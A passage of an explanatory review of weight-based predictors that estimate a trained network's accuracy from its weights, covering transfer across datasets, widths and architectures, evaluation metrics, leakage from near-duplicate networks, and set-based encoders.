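# Transfer of weight-based performance predictors across architectures, datasets and model scale

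## What a weight-based predictor is and how its transfer is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to improve the network's outputs. People normally measure a trained network's accuracy by running it on examples held back from training and calculating the fraction it gets right. A weight-based performance predictor is a second model that takes the trained network's weights as input and estimates the network's accuracy without running it on any data.

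The task took its present form in 2020, when *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues) showed that a few dozen statistics of a small image classifier's weights were enough to predict its accuracy almost perfectly. It is now part of weight space learning, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of trained networks as a kind of data. Much of the early success came from testing predictors on networks similar to those they were trained on. Transfer, which is harder to achieve, is how well a predictor works, without retraining, on networks from a different population, such as those with another architecture, another training dataset or far more weights.

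### How the task works

Building a predictor starts with a model zoo, a collection of trained networks with recorded accuracies. A researcher picks a dataset and a set of training settings, or hyperparameters (the learning rate, the way of drawing the starting weights, the share of the data to use and so on). The researcher then trains a network, stores its weights $W$, and measures its accuracy $T$ on a separate test set. Repeating this with $K$ different settings gives $K$ pairs $(W_k, T_k)$. What remains is ordinary regression: find the function $\hat F$, from weights to a number between 0 and 1, that minimises

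$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat F(W_k)-T_k\right)^2 .$$

$\hat F$ can be a simple statistical model or a neural network. If it is a neural network, it is called a metanetwork, and the network whose weights it reads is called the input network.

Unterthiner and colleagues evaluate $\hat F$ only on weights that training can produce, since a random list of numbers is almost never a working network. They also note that the mapping from weights to accuracy is well defined because the source of the data is fixed. This condition matters for transfer because the same weights can have very different accuracy on different data. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits almost without error would do little better than chance on pictures of clothing. The predictor's input does not include the data the network will be tested on. So if a predictor learns from networks trained on one dataset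 and succeeds on networks trained on another, it can hardly be working out accuracy from the network's function alone. It presumably relies on patterns that successful training leaves in the weights regardless of the dataset. Unterthiner and colleagues said they tested across datasets to find out whether such patterns exist.

### Why read weights when test data would do

Running the network on a held-out sample is a very strong alternative to weight-based prediction, as Unterthiner and colleagues concede at the outset. The sample need not be large, since if a network's true accuracy is 0.80, an estimate from 400 labelled examples has a standard error of 0.02.

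Their main reason for ignoring the data is scientific. They treat accuracy prediction as an indirect way to understand training, because if a few numbers computed from the weights separate good networks from bad ones, those numbers are a clue to what training does. They consider the saved computation a minor advantage. Other researchers emphasize practical uses. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, point to model selection and hyperparameter searches that take less computation. *Model Zoos* (2022), which accompanied a large public collection of trained networks, lists possible uses that include stopping training runs early and checking networks for bias or vulnerability to attack. A predictor could also help someone who downloads a network from a public repository and has no suitable test data for it.

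*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) applies weight-based prediction to networks that are still in training. The predictor estimates each network's final accuracy from its current weights, and the training system uses the estimates to decide which runs in a large population get more computing time. Held-out data cannot provide these estimates directly, because testing a network on it measures only current performance.

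A weight-based predictor saves resources only if it works on networks outside the zoo it was trained on. Someone has to train that zoo first, and anyone who has done so already has the data and the accuracies. For one of their zoos, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, trained 728 image networks of about 21.7 million weights each. The most valuable predictor would learn from small networks and work on big ones. As Ma and colleagues observe, checkpoints (saved copies of a network's weights) of the largest models are the rarest because they take the most compute to train, and the compute needed to train a metanetwork also grows with the size of its input networks.

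### What makes weights hard to read

A regression model normally requires inputs of a fixed length, but networks vary in their number of weights. The small classifiers of Unterthiner and colleagues have 4,970 weights, while a ResNet-18, a standard image network with shortcut connections between layers, has about 11.2 million. A predictor built to take 4,970 numbers cannot take all of a ResNet-18's weights as input. Even when two networks have the same number of weights, the thousandth weight in one may belong to a different layer from the thousandth in the other.

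The other obstacle is permutation symmetry: reordering the hidden neurons of a layer, and reordering the next layer's connections to match, changes the weights but not the function. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the neurons. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^{\top}$. Because $\sigma$ treats every neuron alike, $\sigma(Pz)=P\sigma(z)$, and because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity, the two shuffles cancel and $f$ is unchanged. A layer of 16 neurons has 16! orderings, about 21 trillion. The small classifiers have three such layers, so each of them has roughly $9\times10^{39}$ equivalent sets of weights. Han and colleagues describe these as equivalence classes, in which many points in weight space stand for one function. Permutation is not the only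 source of them. With some activation functions, for instance, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, again with no effect on the output.

A predictor that treats the weights as a plain list has to learn all this from examples. Unterthiner and colleagues tested how well one does so by shuffling the inputs of a predictor trained on raw weight lists. Shuffling parameters within the convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image with small filters) changed the predicted accuracy by less than 0.05 on average, while shuffling the entire list across layers changed it by more than 0.11. The predictor had learned to depend rather little on order within those layers, although nothing in its design required that.

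Later designs deal with both obstacles directly, and they fall into three families:

- Statistics: a layer-statistics predictor (StatNN) replaces each layer with a few summary numbers, such as the mean, variance and quantiles of its weights, which do not depend on the order of the neurons or on how many there are.
- Sets or tokens: the predictor cuts the weight matrices into pieces, often fixed-size slices called weight tokens, and processes the pieces as a set or a sequence of any length.
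- Graphs: a graph metanetwork (GMN) treats neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and passes messages along the edges, so that renumbering the neurons makes no difference.

Each of these designs has limits. A StatNN's input still grows with the number of layers, at 14 numbers per layer in the original version (seven for the weights and seven for the biases, the constants added at each neuron). Any network can be represented as a sequence of tokens, but the order of neurons inside a token still matters unless the design corrects for it. A GMN can take networks of any width as input, but Ma and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee sensible predictions for larger networks. Another group of metanetworks respects permutation symmetry by construction but works only for one fixed width and depth, which rules it out for most questions about transfer.

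### What can change between training and test

If the test networks are a random held-out part of the same zoo, the test is in-distribution, and scores are already high. On a standard zoo of small image classifiers, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which introduces a single encoder for networks of varying architecture and size, reports a rank correlation of 0.933 between predicted and true accuracy, against a best published value of 0.941. A gap that small is of little help to anyone whose networks come from outside the zoo, and those networks can differ from the zoo's in various ways.

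The test networks can differ from the predictor's training networks in dataset, meaning they learned to classify other images, or in architecture, meaning the types of layer and how they connect. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain attention layers, which plain convolutional networks lack. A predictor trained on plain convolutional networks has therefore had no examples of well-trained attention layers.

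Width (the number of neurons or channels per layer) and depth (the number of layers) affect a predictor in different ways. Under the usual rules for starting weights, the variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer, so a layer with four times as many inputs starts with weights that are typically half as large. The output of a predictor that relies on weight variance will therefore change with width, even when the wide and narrow networks perform equally well. Extra depth adds layers but leaves the individual layers looking much the same. The total number of weights depends on both width and depth. In a plain network, it grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth.

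The training recipe covers the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of training, and the rules for adjusting these as networks get wider. Settings that work well at one width often work well at another, so the recipe can help predict performance without the weights. A fair test therefore has to measure how much of a predictor's ranking the hyperparameters alone would reproduce.

Few people now train large networks from scratch. Most instead fine-tune a pretrained network, called the base model, by continuing to train it on their own data. The fine-tuned network still strongly resembles its base, so a predictor trained on networks fine-tuned from one base model may do badly on networks fine-tuned from another, even if both bases have the same architecture and size.

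Finally, the range of accuracies can also change, usually as a side effect of one of the other changes. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained a predictor on vision transformers (transformers that classify images) with an average accuracy of 0.55, then tested it on larger ones that averaged 0.83. A predictor that outputs only values in the range it was trained on will fail on many of those networks, however well it handles size. Publicly available vision transformers of different sizes also come from different pretraining runs, so comparing sizes would also mean comparing base models. To avoid this confound, the group cut networks of every size out of the same eight large base models before fine-tuning.

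### Three scores and a worked example

Squared error is fine for fitting a predictor but misleading for judging transfer. Unterthiner and colleagues had this problem when they applied predictors across datasets. Most of their networks for handwritten digits were above 60% accuracy, while the best of those for greyscale photographs reached about 55%. A predictor fitted to one group was therefore bound to get the other group's accuracies wrong, but it could still rank the networks in roughly the right order.

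Kendall's τ measures order alone. Take every pair of networks and ask whether the predictor ranks the two the same way round as their true accuracies do. With $C$ pairs in the right order, $D$ in the wrong order and $n$ networks,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for a random one. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a τ of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are ordered correctly. Ma and colleagues use $\tau_b$, a variant that adjusts the denominator for ties.

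R² measures the values. Write $y_i$ for the true accuracies in the test group, $\hat y_i$ for the predictions and $\bar y$ for the mean true accuracy. Let $E=\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$ be the predictor's total squared error, and let $V=\sum_i(\bar y-y_i)^2$ be the total squared error of someone who answers $\bar y$ every time. Then

$$R^2=1-\frac{E}{V}.$$

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the test group's mean, and negative for anything worse.

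Recalibrated R² is the R² that remains after shifting and rescaling the predictions in the best possible way:

$$R^2_{\text{recal}}=\max_{a,b}\,R^2\left(y,\;a\hat y+b\right).$$

Suppose five networks have true accuracies 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and a predictor outputs 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, each 0.20 too low. All ten pairs are in the right order, so τ = 1. The squared errors add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. The squared distances of the true values from their mean of 0.80 add up to 0.025, so R² = 1 − 0.20/0.025 = −7. Adding 0.20 to each prediction makes it exact, so the recalibrated R² is 1.

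Milder versions of this occur in practice. Ma and colleagues trained a graph metanetwork on image classifiers with 16 channels per layer and tested it on classifiers with 512. It scored τ = 0.761, R² = −1.450 and recalibrated R² = 0.682. They interpret a low R² with a high recalibrated R² as a sign that the predictor places the networks in the right relative positions but on the wrong scale, and low values of both as a sign that it has failed.

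The appropriate score depends on how the predictor will be used. τ suits choosing the best of fifty networks, because that requires only their order. But τ counts every pair equally, so a predictor can score well by separating very poor networks from decent ones while misordering the few at the top. R² is better for deciding whether a network is accurate enough to use, because that depends on the predicted value itself. Recalibrated R² is useful only as a diagnostic, since finding $a$ and $b$ requires the true accuracies of test networks. It should also be reported with τ, because $a$ may be negative, and a predictor that ranks networks exactly backwards can therefore have a recalibrated R² of 1.

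R² also depends on how varied the test group is. If the errors stay at 0.20 but the true accuracies are spread over 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, R² rises from −7 to 0.5. This is one reason to be cautious about comparing scores from different zoos. A zoo with widely varied hyperparameters contains both failed and good networks, which are easy to tell apart. In a zoo whose members differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights), the accuracies lie close together and, as Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out, the predictor is left trying to predict noise.

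### Pooled scores, groups and near-duplicates

Model zoos often consist of groups, such as networks from four base models. A score pooled over the whole zoo can differ greatly from the score within each group. If a zoo has four equally large groups whose accuracies do not overlap, a predictor could rank the groups correctly but order the networks within each group at random. About three quarters of all pairs join networks from different groups, and the predictor orders all of these correctly. It orders about half of the remaining pairs correctly, so they add about 0 to τ. The pooled τ is therefore about 0.75, while τ within each group is about 0.

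Pooling groups can also make τ lower than it is within each group. Suppose one group of networks has accuracies 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 and another has 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. If a predictor ranks each group perfectly but places the whole weaker group above the stronger one, τ is 1 within each group but −0.2 across all six networks.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues measured both kinds of score on vision transformers fine-tuned from four base models, with test networks from the same four. The table gives τ over all test networks together and the average of the τ values computed separately for each base model. H-GMN is their own graph metanetwork, which also processes a network layer by layer.

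| Predictor | Pooled τ | Mean τ within a base model |
|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.855 | 0.600 |
| GMN | 0.821 | 0.627 |
| H-GMN | 0.885 | 0.802 |

StatNN scored 0.882, 0.785 and 0.825 on three of the base models but −0.092 on the fourth, where its ranking was no better than chance. Neither its average nor its pooled score shows this difference. The pooled score also puts StatNN ahead of the GMN, while the average within base models puts the GMN ahead. The within-group column is the relevant one for someone who already knows which base a network came from and wants to choose among its fine-tuned versions.

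Unlike τ, StatNN's R² rose slightly in the same test, from 0.790 when pooled to 0.804 after removing each base model's mean. The likely reason is that this version of R² sums squared errors over all the networks, so base models whose descendants vary widely in accuracy dominate it, while the averaged τ gives a quarter of its weight to the base model on which StatNN failed.

Near-duplicate networks also inflate scores. If one of two nearly identical networks is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the predictor can do well by matching the second to the first and repeating its recorded accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues suspected this problem in earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, who predicted the gap between training and test accuracy. That study trained three networks per hyperparameter setting, differing only in the random seed, and did not keep all three on the same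 side of the train/test split. The variance of the gap was about $10^{-5}$ among networks with the same setting, against $10^{-3}$ across all networks. A predictor that copied the gap from another network with the same setting would therefore reach an R² of about 0.98.

Unterthiner and colleagues used one seed per setting, so repeats of a setting could not fall on both sides of the split. Other researchers recommend several seeds to prevent a different shortcut, which *Hyper-Representations* (2021) and a later work under the same main title (2024) address. If every network in a zoo shares one seed, they all start from recognisable points in weight space, and a predictor can exploit the starting point instead of the result of training. Varying the seed removes that shortcut, and repeating each setting with several seeds is safe as long as the repeats stay on one side of the split.

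Successive checkpoints of one training run are also near-duplicates. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues kept five from each of 1,600 ResNet-18 runs, 8,000 in all, and split them by run, with 1,120 runs for training, 240 for validation and 240 for testing. Splitting by run is not enough when networks are fine-tuned from the same base model, because they resemble one another even across runs, and a predictor can score well by relating each test network to training networks with the same base. Ruling this out requires testing on networks from a base model that is absent from the training set.

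## Small image classifiers as a guide to other datasets and to ResNets

Unterthiner and colleagues ran the first broad test of transfer in 2020, trying their predictors on new datasets, new widths and a new architecture. The study is now dated, because its networks were tiny even for their time and newer predictors often beat its layer-statistics predictor (StatNN), which is now used mainly as a baseline. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) reports τ between 0.719 and 0.926 for StatNN on five collections of networks, and where StatNN scores 0.719, a graph-based predictor reaches 0.888. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found that StatNN still ranks vision transformers fairly well (τ = 0.795) when their architectures were absent from its training set.

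### The Small CNN Zoo

The study's main product was the Small CNN Zoo, a public collection of networks trained on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the last two in greyscale. For each dataset, the group drew 30,000 combinations of hyperparameters at random and trained one network per combination. After they discarded runs with numerical failures, between 29,987 and 29,999 networks remained per dataset.

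All the networks have the same architecture, with 4,970 weights. Each has three convolutional layers of 16 filters, followed by a step that averages each filter's output to a single number and a final layer that turns those 16 numbers into scores for ten classes. The best networks reach only 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN.

The group trained every network for 86 epochs (passes through its training data), even if it wasn't learning, because they wanted to study networks under general conditions and not only successful ones. Many never learned, and on three of the datasets the accuracies cluster around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The networks also did not overfit, since their accuracy was about the same on training and test images. Both facts affect how much can be concluded from the transfer results.

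The group trained a gradient-boosted predictor (a sum of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) on half of each zoo, using 14 statistics for each of the four layers. The predictor reached an R² between 0.984 and 0.993 on the other half.

### From one dataset to another

Unterthiner and colleagues then applied each predictor, without adjustment, to the zoos from the other three datasets. The table gives Kendall's τ between predicted and true test accuracy.

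| Predictor trained on | MNIST networks | Fashion-MNIST networks | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

On held-out networks trained on the same dataset, τ is 0.85 to 0.93. On networks trained on another dataset it is 0.60 to 0.80, so the predictor still orders 80% to 90% of pairs correctly. This surprised the researchers, who had only scaled the pixel values to a common range and expected the remaining differences between the datasets to change the filters that the networks learn.

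The predicted values drift, probably because average accuracy differs so much between datasets. The spread of accuracies differs too, since the group's reported errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.30 among the MNIST networks and 0.12 among the CIFAR-10 ones. A predictor fitted to one zoo therefore has the wrong centre and scale for the other. The 2024 *Hyper-Representations*, which used learned summaries of the weights instead of fixed statistics, had the same problem on SVHN networks, where its predictions preserved the order but were noticeably biased.

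A predictor that separated failed networks from working ones but ordered the networks within each group at random would already reach a τ of up to 0.5, or 0.6 if all the failed networks had exactly the same accuracy. This separation may account for much of the τ of 0.60 in the transfer from SVHN to MNIST. To reach the τ of 0.80 from MNIST to CIFAR-10, a predictor must also order networks within the groups better than chance.

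### What the statistics may be picking up

Unterthiner and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind the predictions and did not find a consistent one. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the range of the biases in the first and last layers (the largest minus the smallest) often rose and fell with accuracy. Among networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, two optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, the largest bias in the final layer was above 0.1 in every good network and below 0.1 in every near-chance one. The group offered this only as a source of hypotheses. Biases in this zoo start at zero, so a bias still close to zero plausibly marks a network that training has barely changed, which would be a sign of failure on any dataset.

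A less flattering explanation is that the predictor detects the training recipe. Within a zoo, hyperparameters alone predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.918 to 0.935. No single hyperparameter predicted it this well (the learning rate reached at most 0.035), so the signal lies in their combination. All four zoos draw their hyperparameters from the same ranges, and a recipe that fails on digits will often fail on house numbers. The weights also contain information about the recipe, since the 2021 *Hyper-Representations* predicted hyperparameters from them.

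Unterthiner and colleagues don't report the natural control, which is to train a predictor on the hyperparameters of one zoo and test it on another. Without it, one can't tell how much of the 0.60 to 0.80 reflects general marks of good training and how much reflects a shared list of training recipes. Only the general marks would help someone choosing among networks from unknown sources.

### Changing the width

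An appendix to the same study describes an early test of transfer across width. The group trained 10,000 fully connected networks (in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer) on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons per hidden layer. They then fitted a random forest, an average of 32 decision trees, to the layer statistics of the networks of one width on one dataset, and tested it on every other combination of width and dataset.

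τ fell steadily as the width of the test networks moved further from that of the networks the predictor was trained on. For CIFAR-10 networks, τ was 0.92 to 0.94 at the same width, 0.74 to 0.79 when the test networks were twice or half as wide, 0.62 to 0.66 at a factor of four, and 0.56 at a factor of eight. SVHN networks followed the same pattern with somewhat smaller drops, down to 0.63 for a predictor trained at width 8 and tested at width 64.

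When the dataset changed as well, τ fell to between 0.46 and 0.69. The losses from changing dataset and width did not simply add up, and the effect of width depended on the direction of transfer. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 networks of width 8 scored 0.582 on SVHN networks of width 8 and 0.574 on those of width 64, so the extra width barely lowered its score. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 networks of width 64 scored 0.633 on SVHN networks of the same width but only 0.461 on those of width 8. Predictors trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 showed the same asymmetry. This is mildly encouraging for training on small networks to predict large ones, but 64 neurons per layer is still very narrow.

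### The ResNet test

The hardest test in the study used 32-layer ResNets (ResNet-32s). Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues trained 216 of them on colour CIFAR-10 images for *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) and released them in the DEMOGEN collection. Of these, 72 have the standard number of channels, 72 have twice as many and 72 have four times as many. Their test accuracies range from 83% to 93.5%, whereas the best small CIFAR-10 network reaches 56%.

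The 56 statistics could not carry over as they were. They describe four layers, and there is no natural way to decide which of a ResNet's 32 layers correspond to the second and third layers of a small network. The final layer has a counterpart in every classifier, and it always yields 14 numbers, however many channels feed into it. So Unterthiner and colleagues trained their predictor on the final-layer statistics of the small CIFAR-10 networks alone. Within the zoo this costs little, with R² falling from 0.984 to 0.941. (The first layer has a counterpart in a ResNet too, and adding its statistics raised R² in the zoo to 0.971, but the group reports no ResNet test with them.)

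| Kendall's τ | Standard width | Twice as wide | Four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Prediction and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Training accuracy and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

A τ of 0.28 means that the predictor orders 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ranking the ResNets by training accuracy orders 82% to 92% of pairs correctly, depending on the width. Whoever trained the networks already has the training accuracies, but someone who has only the weights cannot use this baseline.

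Unterthiner and colleagues call all of these scores significantly larger than zero, which is fair for the three widths taken together. The individual scores are less certain than 72 networks would suggest, because each set of 72 consists of 24 hyperparameter settings with three near-duplicate repeats each. With 24 independent networks, the τ of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so 0.28 and 0.32 are only about two standard deviations above zero. With so few independent networks, the peak at the middle width may also be due to chance.

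The prediction method probably also hurt the predictions for the ResNets. A decision tree treats all values beyond its outermost threshold alike. If the final layers of the ResNets have statistics outside the range found in the small networks, many different ResNets will receive nearly the same prediction.

It is also unclear whether the predictor learned to predict test accuracy or training accuracy. The two are almost equal in the Small CNN Zoo, so the predictor could not learn to tell them apart there. The ResNets do overfit, and the best of them classify every training image correctly. At all three widths, the predictions agree better with training accuracy than with test accuracy, which Unterthiner and colleagues take as a hint that the predictor uses training accuracy as a shortcut. The evidence comes mostly from the widest networks, where the scores are 0.50 for training accuracy and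 0.32 for test accuracy. At the other widths, the scores differ by only 0.02 and 0.03. If they are right, such a predictor could help to spot runs that failed to learn, but it would be of little use for choosing among networks that have all fitted their training data.

Testing this properly requires networks that are equally accurate on their training data but not on new data. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited researchers to propose measures that predict how well trained networks generalize. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the competition's collection has 550 networks on six image datasets, all with approximately the same training accuracy, so a measure that only tracks training accuracy would have no advantage.

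### Earlier predictors based on margins, and the leakage objection

Before the weight-based work, researchers had tried to predict the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, from a network's behaviour on its own training data. Their raw material was the margin: how far a training example lies from the nearest point at which the network would change its answer. The exact distance is too hard to compute in a deep network, so they used an approximation. For a network $f$ with two classes, whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other, the margin at layer $l$ is roughly

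$$d_l=\frac{y\,f(x_l)}{\lVert\nabla_{x_l} f(x_l)\rVert},$$

where $x_l$ is the layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) for that example and $y$ is the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$. The formula divides the size of the output by how fast the output changes as the activations move. Before using these distances, researchers divide them by a measure of how spread out the activations are, since otherwise one could inflate the margins by rescaling the weights.

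Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019), in *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, tried to make one such predictor work across datasets and architectures. They trained up to 13,500 small fully connected networks to separate two interleaved spirals of points. The spirals came in 27 variants, with different numbers of loops, noise levels and numbers of training points, and each variant had five random versions. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 4 to 16 neurons. For every layer, they recorded five percentiles of the margins. Because depth varied, they either summed these over the layers or fed them one layer at a time into a recurrent network, which can process sequences of any length.

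With a separate predictor for each spiral variant, R² was about 0.96. A single predictor for all variants did much worse, with an R² of 0.584 for the recurrent version and 0.390 for a linear one. Margins are hard to compare between datasets, since networks that separate tightly coiled spirals tend to have smaller margins at the input than those that separate loose ones. On spiral variants absent from training, R² fell only slightly further, to 0.555 for the recurrent predictor. The title's claim of independence overstates the result, because every dataset was a spiral and every architecture was a small fully connected network. The method also needs the training data, which a weight-based predictor does not.

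Unterthiner and colleagues also suspected leakage here, meaning near-duplicate networks on both sides of the split. Yak and colleagues had split their networks by the random version of the spiral, so up to four networks in the training set could match a test network in hyperparameters and kind of spiral, differing only in the exact points. But Yak and colleagues had also run a stricter test, in which no hyperparameter setting appeared on both sides of the split. For the separate predictors, R² fell from 0.965 to 0.964 with an ordinary neural network as the predictor and from 0.959 to 0.945 with the recurrent one. For the single recurrent predictor, it fell from 0.584 to 0.527. Leakage therefore explains little of their result. Their test on new spiral variants is also limited, because the same 100 hyperparameter settings appear to recur on both sides, and they report no test in which both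 the settings and the spirals are new.

The objection applies more strongly to the margin study behind DEMOGEN. Jiang and colleagues fitted a linear model to 20 margin statistics and tested it on a held-out tenth of the networks, repeating this ten times. Because there were three repeats of every setting and the split was random, about 99% of the held-out ResNets would have had at least one near-duplicate among the training networks. But a linear model with 20 inputs has little capacity to memorise 194 networks, and its R² on the held-out CIFAR-10 ResNets was 0.81, well below the roughly 0.98 that copying a near-duplicate's gap would give. The predictor was therefore probably not just copying, but its score on such a split is still weak evidence of how it would do on settings absent from training.

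## Set encoders that accept networks of any shape

Unterthiner and colleagues' predictor needed a fixed number of inputs, so when they tried it on ResNets, they had to discard the statistics of every layer except the last. *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction with a set encoder that turns a network with any number of layers, each of any size, into one vector of fixed length. A small neural network then predicts accuracy from that vector. The paper also introduced two transfer tests, one across datasets and one across architectures.

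### Set functions

The encoder consists of functions that take any number of vectors as input. A set-to-set function returns one output vector for each input vector, and reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, so $\Phi(\pi x)=\pi\,\Phi(x)$ for every reordering $\pi$. A set-to-vector function returns a single vector that does not depend on the order of the inputs, so $\Gamma(\pi x)=\Gamma(x)$.

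DeepSets, a simple design that serves below as a baseline, computes

$$\Gamma(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\})=\rho\Big(\sum_{i}\phi(x_i)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\rho$ are small neural networks. Since $\phi$ processes each element alone, the elements cannot influence one another before the sum. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, used attention instead, in which each element scores its similarity to every other element and takes an average weighted by those scores. For the set-to-vector step, one learned vector attends to the whole set, so a few informative elements can dominate the result. On a toy task, finding the largest number in a set, attention had a mean absolute error of 0.21, against 2.13 for plain averaging. (Taking the maximum directly, which is exactly what the task needs, gave 0.14.) The set encoder uses these attention functions at every stage.

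### From weights to one vector

Attention among $n$ elements requires $n^2$ comparisons, which is too many for a large layer. The encoder therefore cuts each layer into chunks of a fixed size $c$. Take a fully connected layer with three inputs and two neurons, and let $c=4$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.1&0.4\\0.7&-0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Flattening the matrix row by row gives six numbers. The encoder appends two zeros to make the length a multiple of four, then cuts the list into (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.7) and (−0.3, 0.5, 0, 0). A mask, here (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), marks which entries are real weights.

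In the accuracy experiments $c$ is 32. One layer connects 36 inputs to 20 neurons and so has 720 weights, which the encoder pads with 16 zeros and splits into 23 chunks. Attention over the whole layer would take 518,400 comparisons, while attention within the chunks takes 23,552. For convolutional layers, the encoder flattens only the input and output channels and keeps each filter whole, so a layer with 16 input channels, 16 output channels and 3×3 filters gives 256 elements of nine weights each, which fill eight chunks.

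Andreis and colleagues say they choose chunk sizes that keep the weights of one neuron together, but no single size does this for every width. A chunk of 32 holds the weights of two neurons if each has 16 inputs. If each has 36 inputs, the first chunk holds 32 of the first neuron's weights, and the second holds the remaining four and 28 from the next neuron.

The encoder then works upwards from chunks to layers to the whole network:

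1. For each chunk $w$, a set-to-set function $\Phi_1$ relates the weights to one another and turns each into a longer vector. The encoder adds codes for the layer's type (convolutional or fully connected) and its position between input and output. A second set-to-set function and a set-to-vector function then compress the chunk: $u=\Gamma_1[\Phi_2(P(\Phi_1(w)))]$, where $P$ adds the codes.
2. For each layer, the same kind of processing combines the chunk vectors $u_1,\dots,u_q$ into one layer vector, again with a position code. The encoder treats weights and biases separately and merges them afterwards.
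3. For the network, a last pair of set functions combines the layer vectors, with their position codes, into one vector $z$.

All these functions are trained together with the small network that maps $z$ to an accuracy. Every stage accepts any number of elements, so a single trained encoder can take deeper or wider networks as input. The encoder can also process the chunks one at a time, which can keep memory use modest.

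### Learning the symmetry instead of building it in

An ideal encoder would ignore the reorderings of hidden neurons that permutation symmetry allows and respond to all others. Earlier metanetworks achieved this by tying some of their own weights, forcing them to be equal so that the allowed reorderings could not affect the output. But someone has to work out the ties for a given list of layers, and the metanetwork has to process neighbouring layers together.

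The set encoder handles layers separately and uses a penalty during training. If $f$ is the encoder and $g$ a reordering that preserves the input network's function, training minimises

$$\sum_{W}\ell\big(f(W),T\big)+\nu\sum_{W}\sum_{g}\tfrac12\big\lVert f(W)-f(gW)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error, $T$ the true accuracy and $\nu$ the strength of the penalty. The second term is large when two equivalent copies of a network get different outputs.

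The penalty comes from Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*. They called it logit invariance because they applied it to a classifier's logits, the raw scores behind its class probabilities. On handwritten digits rotated by quarter turns, a network with the symmetry built in reached 94.6% accuracy with an invariance error of zero. A network that was only trained on rotated copies reached 94.0%, but its invariance error was 98.6. The penalty reduced the error to 0.02 and the accuracy to 87.9%. They had tuned it to enforce near-complete invariance, so a weaker penalty might reduce accuracy less.

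Moskalev and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a side effect of the penalty, which makes the network less sensitive to changes of every kind, including those that matter for the task. They prove a version of this for a linear network $h(x)=Wx$ and a single transformation, where minimising the penalty cannot increase the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any input. Andreis and colleagues cite this proof as a guarantee that their encoder learns the right symmetry. The proof is much weaker than that, because their encoder is not linear and the bound concerns overall sensitivity. A predictor that became less sensitive to weights in general could also miss some of the differences between good and bad networks. One finding on images does favour the penalty for transfer, because the invariance it produced held up under a severe change in the inputs, while invariance learned only from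 transformed examples degraded quickly.

Andreis and colleagues tested the parts of their encoder on implicit neural representations, small networks that each store one signal in their weights. Each network had learned a sine wave with a frequency between 0.5 and 10, and the encoder predicted that frequency. Its mean squared error was 0.098, against 0.209 for the best competitor, which has the symmetry built in, and 0.937 for StatNN. Removing the penalty raised the error only to 0.156, while removing the position codes and the layer-by-layer structure raised it to 7.452, about the error of always guessing the average frequency. Changing the chunk size alone moved the error between 0.056 and 0.118. They also found that the penalty has a large effect only for fully connected networks like these, so it probably contributes little to the results on image classifiers.

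### Across datasets, with the architecture fixed

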